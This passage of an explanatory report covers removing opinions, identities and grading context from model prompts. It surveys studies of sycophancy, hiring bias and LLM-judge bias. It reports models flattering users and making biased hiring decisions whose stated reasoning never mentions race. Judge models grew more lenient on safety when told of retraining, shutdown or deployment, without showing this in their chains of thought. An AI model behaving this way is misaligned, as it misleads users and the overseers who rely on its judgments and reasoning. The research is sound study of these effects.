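The last two rows probably differ because a separate step keeps the original message from the model that answers. When one model both rewrites the message and answers it, "I believe" is still in its context as it writes the reply. Weston and Sukhbaatar saw the same pattern when they kept the original alongside the rewrite. Dubois and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, though, and a model may also do both tasks less well when it has to do them in a single reply.

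Some of the rewritten questions still hinted at the user's view. The claim that Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", which invites a particular answer. Dubois and colleagues give five examples of negative claims, and the rewritten questions kept the "not" in three of them. A stricter instruction to the rewriter, or a program that checks for leftover negatives, might reduce the remaining sycophancy.

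The absolute level of sycophancy measured depends heavily on who is grading. The two judges differed by 1.44 on the log-odds scale, almost as much as the 1.68 between the best remedy and none. The analysis adjusted for this, and the ranking of the remedies held. In the untreated condition, the model began its reply by repeating the user's claim in quotation marks, which may have looked like agreement to the judges. Because the questions had no clear answers, the test can show that replies became less flattering but not that they became more accurate.

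The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises developers to add a rewriting instruction to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This version uses fewer resources but is less effective. Users can get much of the benefit themselves by asking whether something is true instead of stating that it is.

### Changing "I" to "the user"

A lighter edit keeps the claim and changes only the grammar, so that "I believe" becomes "the user believes". Dubois and colleagues tested this on first-person claims, with the model making the change at the start of its reply. The estimate fell only from 1.42 to 1.19. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic did better, at 0.73. (These numbers come from a separate analysis with its own average, so they can't be set against those in the table above.)

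The weak result is unsurprising, because the edit hides almost nothing: the model still learns what the belief is and that the user holds it. Attributing the claim to somebody else hides more. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in October 2026. It took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added support for a wrong answer. The models followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than when it came from the user. They still followed it sometimes, so deleting the claim is safer than reattributing it.

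Deleting the user's opinion only works if the message states it. In requests for personal advice, the opinion is often an unstated assumption. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ELEPHANT for such requests. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies on average, compared with 60% for human advisers. For example, someone who asks how to approach a difficult coworker assumes that the coworker is the difficult one. Turning this message into a question doesn't help, because it already is one. The rewriter would have to spot the assumption and ask what happened between the two people.

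Other remedies had mixed results on ELEPHANT. Cheng and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the models' verdicts with the top comment on each post. Asking for direct advice, even if critical, was the best remedy for most models. With it, GPT-4o excused 41% of blameworthy users, down from 52%, but condemned 10% of blameless users, up from 5%. Llama 4 Scout overcorrected. It excused 8% of blameworthy users, down from 34%, but condemned 77% of blameless users, up from 38%. Had the test counted only undeserved approval, this change would have looked like a large improvement. None of the remedies improved on the unaided performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

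### Opinions stored in memory

Rewriting the latest message leaves the rest of the context unchanged. Many chatbots also keep a profile of the user from earlier conversations, which can have the same effect as a stated opinion. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State measured this effect using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent an average of 90 messages each to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

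The table shows the rate with no earlier context and how many percentage points it changed when the model also received the student's conversations or a memory profile that a model had distilled from them.

| | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
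| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the full conversations it was based on. This may be because the profile came with a prompt to personalise the reply, which the models may have treated as a request to please the user. Outsiders can't inspect how commercial products build and use memory, so the effects in those products may be larger or smaller.

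Sycophancy also rose when Jain and colleagues filled the context with machine-written conversations on factual topics, which contained nothing about the user. It rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The Llama 4 Scout result is the least reliable, because long contexts often made the model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude those cases. Still, removing every opinion from a long conversation may not return a model to its blinded baseline, though starting a fresh context might.

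The results differed for explanations of policy, which the students rated for agreement with their own views. Having the conversations in context made no significant difference overall, but explanations moved closer to a student's politics when the model could guess those politics accurately. These effects don't require the user to state an opinion, so a rewriter that looks for phrases like "I believe" would miss them.

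Personal information doesn't always make a model more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (March 2026), Kelley and Riedl compared nine models' replies with and without a description of the user. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B. The users were fictional, with randomly chosen ages, jobs and personalities. A model judge picked which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality, so 50% means the description made no difference.

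When the model gave advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. Knowing something about the user seems to have helped the model question how the user saw the problem. On the Reddit posts, personalisation made the replies warmer but didn't change how the models assigned blame. In debates, where the model defended a position and the user agreed or disagreed, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal details strengthen the behaviour the model's role calls for, which is independent judgment in an adviser and getting along in a peer.

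This partly conflicts with the results from MIT and Penn State, where memory profiles made advice on similar Reddit dilemmas much more indulgent. That study used profiles from real people and prompted the models to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl used random personas and gave no instructions about them. The two studies also tested different models. Real profiles better reflect how people use chatbots, so the MIT and Penn State figures are probably the better guide to the risk, but the disagreement is a reason to test a particular product before removing its memory.

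Kelley and Riedl also provide a check on rewriting a message to say "the user". In debates with Qwen3 235B, a third-person profile had nearly the same effect as a first-person one when the user disagreed (82.5% and 84.5%, respectively), while neutral text with no personal relevance had no effect.

### When pushback contains evidence

The most serious objection to removing the user's side of a conversation is that the user may be right and may have said why. A user who quotes a reference book gives the model a reason to change its answer, while one who only asks "Are you sure?" does not. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026) measured the effects of these two kinds of message separately in four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B).

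When the user only proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the two Llama models abandoned more than 70% of their correct answers, Gemma 50% and Qwen 17%. When the models started with a wrong answer and received a note containing real evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their answers. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at correcting itself from evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself from evidence by 54 points. Training on both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two skills did not both improve.

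Shapira and colleagues found the same link in much newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described in the prompt as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it in 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Although prompts against sycophancy mentioned only the user, they also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what people call sycophancy is an ordinary response to new information that gives the user's word too much weight. Consistent with this, the models deferred to the user about as much when they were told that only a private grader would see the answer.

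Removing the user's opinion from a message doesn't make the model less willing to learn from evidence, but it helps only if the rewriter keeps the evidence. Neither Weston and Sukhbaatar nor Dubois and colleagues tested this, because the users in their studies gave opinions without evidence. A rewriter that reduced every message to a one-line question would have scored well in both studies, but it would be useless to a user who included the relevant document in their message.

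The rewriter also has to record where each claim came from. In the August study, the same evidence corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented it as a personal opinion than when it appeared as a reference note. Restating a user's evidence neutrally might therefore help the model use it, but it can also make a guess look like a fact. Shapira and colleagues found that claims from apparently credible sources moved models far more than the user's own belief did, so changing "I think my doctor said it was safe" to "A doctor said it was safe" could do more harm than leaving the message alone.

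### One message, before and after

Suppose a tenant writes:

> I'm certain my landlord has to return my deposit. The lease gives him 30 days to send a list of deductions. I moved out 45 days ago and nothing has come. He claims he posted it in the second week, which is obviously a lie. I have dated photos of the flat looking spotless. Back me up here.

A good rewrite might be:

> A tenant moved out 45 days ago. The tenant says the lease gives the landlord 30 days to send a list of deductions from the deposit, and that no list has arrived. The landlord says he posted it in the second week. The tenant has dated photos of the flat and describes it as spotless. Does the landlord have to return the deposit?

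The rewrite drops the tenant's certainty, the request for support and the accusation of lying, because none of them affects the answer. It keeps the dates, the lease, the photos and the landlord's reply, and identifies who made each claim. Asking only "Does a landlord have to return a tenant's deposit?" would remove the opinion just as well, but the model could then give only a general answer. Writing "The landlord never sent the list" would present the tenant's side of a disputed point as fact.

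The answering model can probably guess that the tenant wrote the message, since most of the details come from the tenant's side. A rewrite can't supply the landlord's missing evidence, but it can leave the gap visible, so that the model is more likely to ask for proof of posting or the exact wording of the lease.

If the tenant's memory profile is available, the rewriter should take the country or state from it, because deposit law depends on it. The rewriter can leave out the tenant's politics and past quarrels with the landlord. Other questions need more of the profile, especially when a user's safety depends on personal facts such as an illness.

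Suppose the model answers that the tenant may not get the whole deposit back, and the tenant objects. The rewriter should remove "You're wrong, everyone knows this" but keep the text of the relevant clause, even if the tenant pastes it in anger. "I'm a housing lawyer" is harder to classify. It contains no information about this lease, but if it is true, the tenant's opinion may be more reliable than the model's, and hiding it would make the answer worse. The rewriter could pass on the claimed profession as unverified, along with any legal reasoning, and leave out the demand for agreement.

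The answer has to go back to a person who is upset and wanted support. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting can change what a user meant and remove reassurance where it is appropriate. A final model could read the original message and soften the answer, but it would also see the opinion the rewrite removed. In the dispute experiment with a blinded copy, models were more likely to reject the copy's verdict when it went against the user. To guard against this, a developer who wants a kinder reply can have a program insert the verdict unchanged and let the final model write only the text around it.

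## Removing signs of identity from prompts and job applications

A message can sway a model even when it contains no opinion. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added lines such as "I am unemployed" to questions unrelated to employment. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on one set of questions differed by up to 3.8% depending on who was supposedly asking.

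The model did not seem to lose any knowledge. Simple classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity told true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy, whatever the stated identity. The identity apparently affected which answer the model gave, so the researchers tried removing it from the prompt. They presented their method in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

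### Deciding which details matter

A small language-processing program first marks every mention of age, race, religion, education and similar attributes. A language model then assesses whether removing each one would change what information the question calls for. The detail stays if the answer would be entirely different without it, or if the model's assessment is uncertain.

The model then deletes the remaining identity details, or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual", and answers the rewritten question. In an optional last stage, a model adjusts the style of the answer to suit the user, for example by using simpler language for a high school student. A check then compares the adjusted answer with the neutral one, and the user gets the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

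One user mentioned being in high school and then asked about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The rewrite dropped the mention of high school but kept "Jewish males". Two of the researchers read 500 rewrites and approved 98.8% of them. Most of the 500 were easy, because a template had supplied the identity and it had no connection to the question. One of the mistakes removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Another kept "I am a full-time worker" in front of a question about whether Americans are working longer hours.

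The tests covered 18 identities: three levels of education, four religions, three races, two employment statuses, three ages and three genders. To measure bias, Zhang and colleagues averaged the distance between a model's score for each identity and its mean score across all 18. If a model scored 80% for half the identities and 82% for the rest, its bias would be one point. The table shows the bias before and after rewriting, in points out of 100.

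| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.89 → 0.15 | 1.50 → 0.35 | 0.86 → 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge) | 0.34 → 0.18 | 4.48 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| AmbigQA (questions with several readings) | 0.40 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| Do-Not-Answer (requests a model should refuse) | 0.76 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.55 | 0.98 → 0.55 |

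Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced bias by an average of 66.3%, though most of the differences were below one point to begin with. The method did not noticeably harm the answers, and Llama's scores stayed within about a point of its blinded baseline on all four benchmarks. In a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method reduced bias on TruthfulQA from 0.59 to 0.11.

Telling the models not to use or assume any identity was less reliable, and it increased the bias on Do-Not-Answer in all three models. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method closer to rewriting. It replaces social details with neutral labels, asks the resulting question, and then asks the original question with the neutral answer attached. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method helped the two smaller models on TruthfulQA but left Llama's bias unchanged. This may be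 because the second question puts the original wording back in the context, which also weakened the rewriting of opinions described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues' method handles only identities that users state outright, so it doesn't address a writing style that suggests the user's age or education. They tested it only on questions with objective answers.

### Bias in screening job applications

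Signs of identity are harder to remove from job applications because they are mixed in with the qualifications. The legal stakes are also higher. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. Earlier studies that did this used prompts that gave little context, and found that an instruction against discrimination removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks got the same result in June 2025. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers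 page. In some tests they told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. When the prompt included Meta's description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the passages about diversity from that description made little difference.

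All these prompts contained an anti-bias instruction. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The gap in the Meta test disappeared when the three commercial models were asked to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

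Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated grounds that her military computing skills were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

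Newer models do not all share this bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, chose applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. However, these prompts described each job only by its firm, title, location and posting date. They did not describe the company's culture or include an instruction to accept only the top 10%, so GPT-5.4 mini might behave differently when given a company's full hiring materials.

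The paired applications differ only in names and pronouns, so deleting both would make each pair identical and remove the gap. An employer can do this cheaply and without knowing which group a model favours. But real applicants from different groups also tend to differ in other details.

### Why a deleted attribute can still have an effect

Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models they tested again favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges, despite the anti-bias instructions.

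An invented example shows how a proxy does this. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 equally qualified people from group B apply for jobs. In the past, managers hired 60% of applicants from group A and 30% of applicants from group B. Of the current applicants, 80 from group A and 20 from group B belong to a rowing club, which the managers ignored when hiring.

An employer now trains a model on these past decisions after deleting the group. The managers hired

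80 × 60% + 20 × 30% = 54

of the 100 club members, and

20 × 60% + 80 × 30% = 36

of the 100 non-members. The model therefore learns to give members a 54% chance and non-members a 36% chance. Its average prediction is 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B. Deleting the group has reduced the gap from 30 points to about 11, but a second, independent proxy of the same strength would raise it to about 16.

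The final decisions can show a wider gap between the groups than the predictions do. If the employer interviews everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, all the club members get an interview and nobody else does. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap twice as large as in the managers' decisions.

Researchers knew about this problem well before language models. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) surveys work showing that ignoring variables related to a protected attribute increases the risk of discrimination. It cites redlining, in which American banks marked areas on maps where they would not lend. Its examples of proxies include working hours for gender and personality tests for disability. Many methods for controlling proxies require someone to list them first, and this is difficult when the input is free text.

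A mention of a rowing club is easy to delete because it has no bearing on the job. A college or previous employer may reveal both an applicant's group and something about their ability, so deleting it can make the decision less accurate.

Karvonen and Marks instead tried to remove the attribute inside the model. They found the patterns in its internal activity that distinguish Black from white people and men from women, then set each to a neutral midpoint whenever the model read an application. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though they had not used colleges to find the patterns. This result is their best evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to a college's prestige.

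The edit requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate in a realistic test from 54% to 67%, a larger increase than was needed to close the gap.

### Whether models act on what they can infer

Models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from an anonymous résumé. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in March 2026 on 4,100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages revealed ethnicity, and activities and hobbies revealed gender.

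Résumés with details suggesting a Chinese or white man generally did best, and those suggesting an Indian or Malay woman tended to do worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points, whether models compared two résumés or scored each one separately.

Deleting the languages from a résumé would not reliably hide the applicant's background. In September 2026, *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models, including Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 26B and Phi-4, on 620 résumés written for jobs in Sydney. All the résumés listed only English, but they differed in a short passage about interests and community work. The models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with faint clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

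Yet the passages barely affected the applicants' scores. Any consistent difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. A model's ability to infer someone's background therefore doesn't show that it will use the inference. The test may have missed some effects, because most models shortlisted every candidate.

Chen and Xiao also found that a test's design can create apparent bias. When models had to choose between two résumés, they appeared to select minority applicants at only 39% of the rate for Anglo applicants, but they were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. The disparity disappeared when they could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues had allowed ties and shown each pair in both orders, so this flaw does not explain their results. The studies used different countries, identity clues and models, so an employer has good reason to test its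 own system.

Applicants who use AI to write their résumés may add new clues to their identity. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained detectable in German résumés written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models, even after the researchers anonymised them and made the language gender-neutral.

### When a model ignores the evidence along with the attribute

Developers can also train a model not to use race or gender, rather than removing them from the text. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* shows how this could go wrong. In its guessing game, the model must work out which of two urns some coloured chips were drawn from. The model sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and must estimate how reliable the participant is. If its estimate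 is 50%, the report is worthless to it.

The researchers tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The clearest racial gap was in GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort, which treated 46% of reports from people described as Black as worthless, compared with 9% for people described as white. When it did use a report, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 85% compared with 81%. Their average reliability was therefore

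0.54 × 85% + 0.46 × 50% ≈ 69%,

compared with 78% for white participants. An audit that left out the discarded reports would have concluded that the model favoured Black participants.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra discarded more reports from white participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant racial difference in the main comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 often refused to answer, and refused more often when the participant was Black (66% compared with 41%).

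Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made the results worse, and it then discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Scoring the model's estimates over twelve rounds and showing it each time whether the report had been true nearly eliminated the racial gap in four of the five configurations tested. Employers could rarely do the same, because they never learn how well rejected applicants would have performed.

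The paper's explanation is that training models with a rule against using race also teaches them to ignore the person. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare models trained with and without such a rule. If it is right, hiding the description is safer than training a model to disregard it. But Haiku and Sonnet also discarded many reports from people with no description, so hiding it would not solve the whole problem.

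Redaction also has to remove the identity without removing relevant facts stated alongside it. Suppose a patient writes, "As a Muslim, I was fasting when I fainted." Zhang and colleagues instruct the rewriter to remove the whole clause or sentence that expresses an irrelevant identity. If the rewriter classified the patient's religion as irrelevant and deleted the sentence, the fasting would be missing from the prompt the answering model receives.

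### Comparing the result with a harmless edit

All these tests change a prompt and measure how the answer changes, but almost any edit can change an answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, May 2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The first figure alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

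Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each identity edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words, because larger paraphrases change more answers. They applied this check to a medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the 5 involved gender. On a well-known set of decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters, none of 14 demographic comparisons showed an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

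The check can still detect bias. When Yang and colleagues changed a biography from male to female, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B became less likely to classify the person as a professor rather than a nurse. The shift was about half a logit, too small to change many answers. An effect that fails the check may also be real, because some paraphrases change the meaning and make the threshold too strict. The medical study had only 100 cases, which makes small effects hard to detect.

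The objection applies most strongly to Zhang and colleagues' results. Their measure counts any movement in the scores as bias, and they did not test a harmless line such as "I am left-handed". Llama's average deviation on TruthfulQA was 0.89 points, or about seven of the 790 questions, in a single run. Rewriting also makes the prompts nearly identical, which would reduce the variation whatever its cause. The method makes answers more consistent, but it is unclear how much of the inconsistency was due to identity. Christian and Mazor's distances from the blinded baseline have a similar weakness, because removing race and gender also changes the prompt.

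The hiring results based on names are more reliable. Both applications in a pair contain a name, and general sensitivity to wording should favour each group about equally often. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Karvonen and Marks's college test is weaker because it used only four colleges, so a quirk of one college's name could have affected the result.

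The guessing game included harmless descriptions from the start. Models also discarded more reports when the participant was described as left-handed, tall or late than when there was no description. Comparing Black participants with undescribed ones would therefore exaggerate the effect of race, but comparing them with white participants avoids this.

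## Grading answers without knowing who wrote them or what depends on the grade

Model judges now do much of the grading that people once did. They rank chatbots, filter out unsafe answers and decide whether a draft needs another revision. Besides the question and answer, a judge's prompt often includes details such as the author's name, the grade of an earlier draft or what will happen to a model that does badly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, each of these details changed the grades given to identical texts. A program can easily delete them, but hiding an answer's style from a judge that wrote the answer itself is harder.

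### Who supposedly wrote the text

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

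When the prompt gave no author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. On those topics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 3 for o3-mini and 5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

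Some individual ratings dropped sharply when the description of the author changed. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of an argument for universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American, because the argument did not match the American system.

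Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and judge the statement by that position. They do not attribute the effect to hostility towards Chinese people. If they are right, the rating partly measures how typical the statement is of its supposed author, which the user didn't ask about. The models were rating their agreement with opinions, so the effect could be much smaller when they mark a maths exam.

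Models usually agreed slightly less with a statement when told they had written it, whether or not they had. Only o3-mini agreed slightly more. So a model's preference for its own work, where it exists, doesn't depend on being told which work is its own.

A press release about the study from the science news service idw recommends running the same evaluation with and without naming the source and treating any change in the result as a warning.

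### What depends on the grade

In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues told judges what would happen to the model they were grading. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The set included harmless responses, refusals, openly harmful responses, and responses that were harmful in ways a lenient judge might excuse.

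Each judge evaluated every response under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in all. One prompt was neutral. Another stated that low scores would lead to retraining, another that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and the last that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

The promise of deployment caused the largest change. When DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses to requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, it labelled 33.1% unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the deployment prompt, a drop of 9.8 points. The threat of retraining lowered the rate by 7.1 points. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, because deployment would expose more people to an unsafe model.

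They report an average shift towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the prompt. These figures are supposed to cover two safety benchmarks, but averaging the paper's detailed results for both gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and 3 towards strictness. On WildGuard, the other benchmark, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer harmless responses.

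The neutral prompt was one short sentence, and each of the other prompts added a paragraph marked as important. Gupta and colleagues did not test a similar paragraph that mentioned no consequences, so part of the shift may come from adding any text, as with the identity edits in the previous section. This would help explain why a threat and a promise had similar effects.

Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence" to see whether the judges' reasoning revealed the influence. They found none of these words and concluded that reading the reasoning would not expose the bias. This is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning in the hiring tests never mentioned the race or gender that had changed its decisions. But their list also included "production" and "permanently", which should turn up occasionally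 in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work properly.

So the evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Withholding the consequences of a grade is still sensible, because it has no downside and a judge doesn't need to know them to decide whether a response is safe.

### Earlier grades

Systems that revise a text in several rounds often leave the previous grade in the prompt when asking for the next one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how this affected eight LLM judges in August 2026. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

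In the blinded version, the judge saw the task, the text and the rubric (the list of grading criteria). In a second version, it also saw a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew this score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text. A third version mentioned the revision but gave no score. Including repeated runs, there were 192,000 attempted gradings.

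The table shows how the note with the earlier score changed the average score and the share of texts that passed.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
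| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The increases in the last column were too uncertain to count as real changes.

Whether GPT-4.1 saw an earlier score seems to have mattered more than how high that score was. On one creative-writing task, it had a 93% chance of giving a 5 when it saw no earlier score. When it saw one, it almost always gave a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also included the attempt number, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the score itself.

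Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score did not help on the one summary used for this test. The score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to work through each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning was more useful on 441 marketing messages that a small model had sorted into three categories for compliance with a messaging company's rules. Human reviewers had determined the correct categories. When the small model had been wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of its labels without seeing them and 11% when it saw them. When the small model had been right, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a false label instead, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With the warning, its accuracy on these messages was 74% whether or not it saw the false label. But even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the small model's errors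 when it saw the old labels (23%) than when it didn't (30%).

GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels in this experiment, so the results do not show what a company would gain by hiding a normal mixture of right and wrong ones. Without any labels, GPT-4.1 was right about 49% of all 441 messages, while the small model had been right about 50%. Under the copying rule from the earlier worked example, showing GPT-4.1 the real labels would have barely changed its overall accuracy. But a second check is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and a judge that copies the first label will catch fewer of them. A designer can get the second grade without showing the judge the first, then compare the two.

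### When a judge recognises its own answer

A model acting as a judge can often tell which of two unlabelled answers is its own, because models have habits of wording. Some researchers believe this recognition is one cause of self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers over better ones by others.

Mahbub and Feng (2026; workshop version September 2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to weaken the preference by disguising the style of the judge's own answers. Their main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read passages averaging about 4,200 words, answered a multiple-choice question about each and gave a short reason. The models then compared pairs of these answers, with access to the passage.

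Mahbub and Feng used only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, so they could separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. They asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and discarded any verdict that changed. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although its answer was right in only 66%. Weaker models tended to underrate their own answers.

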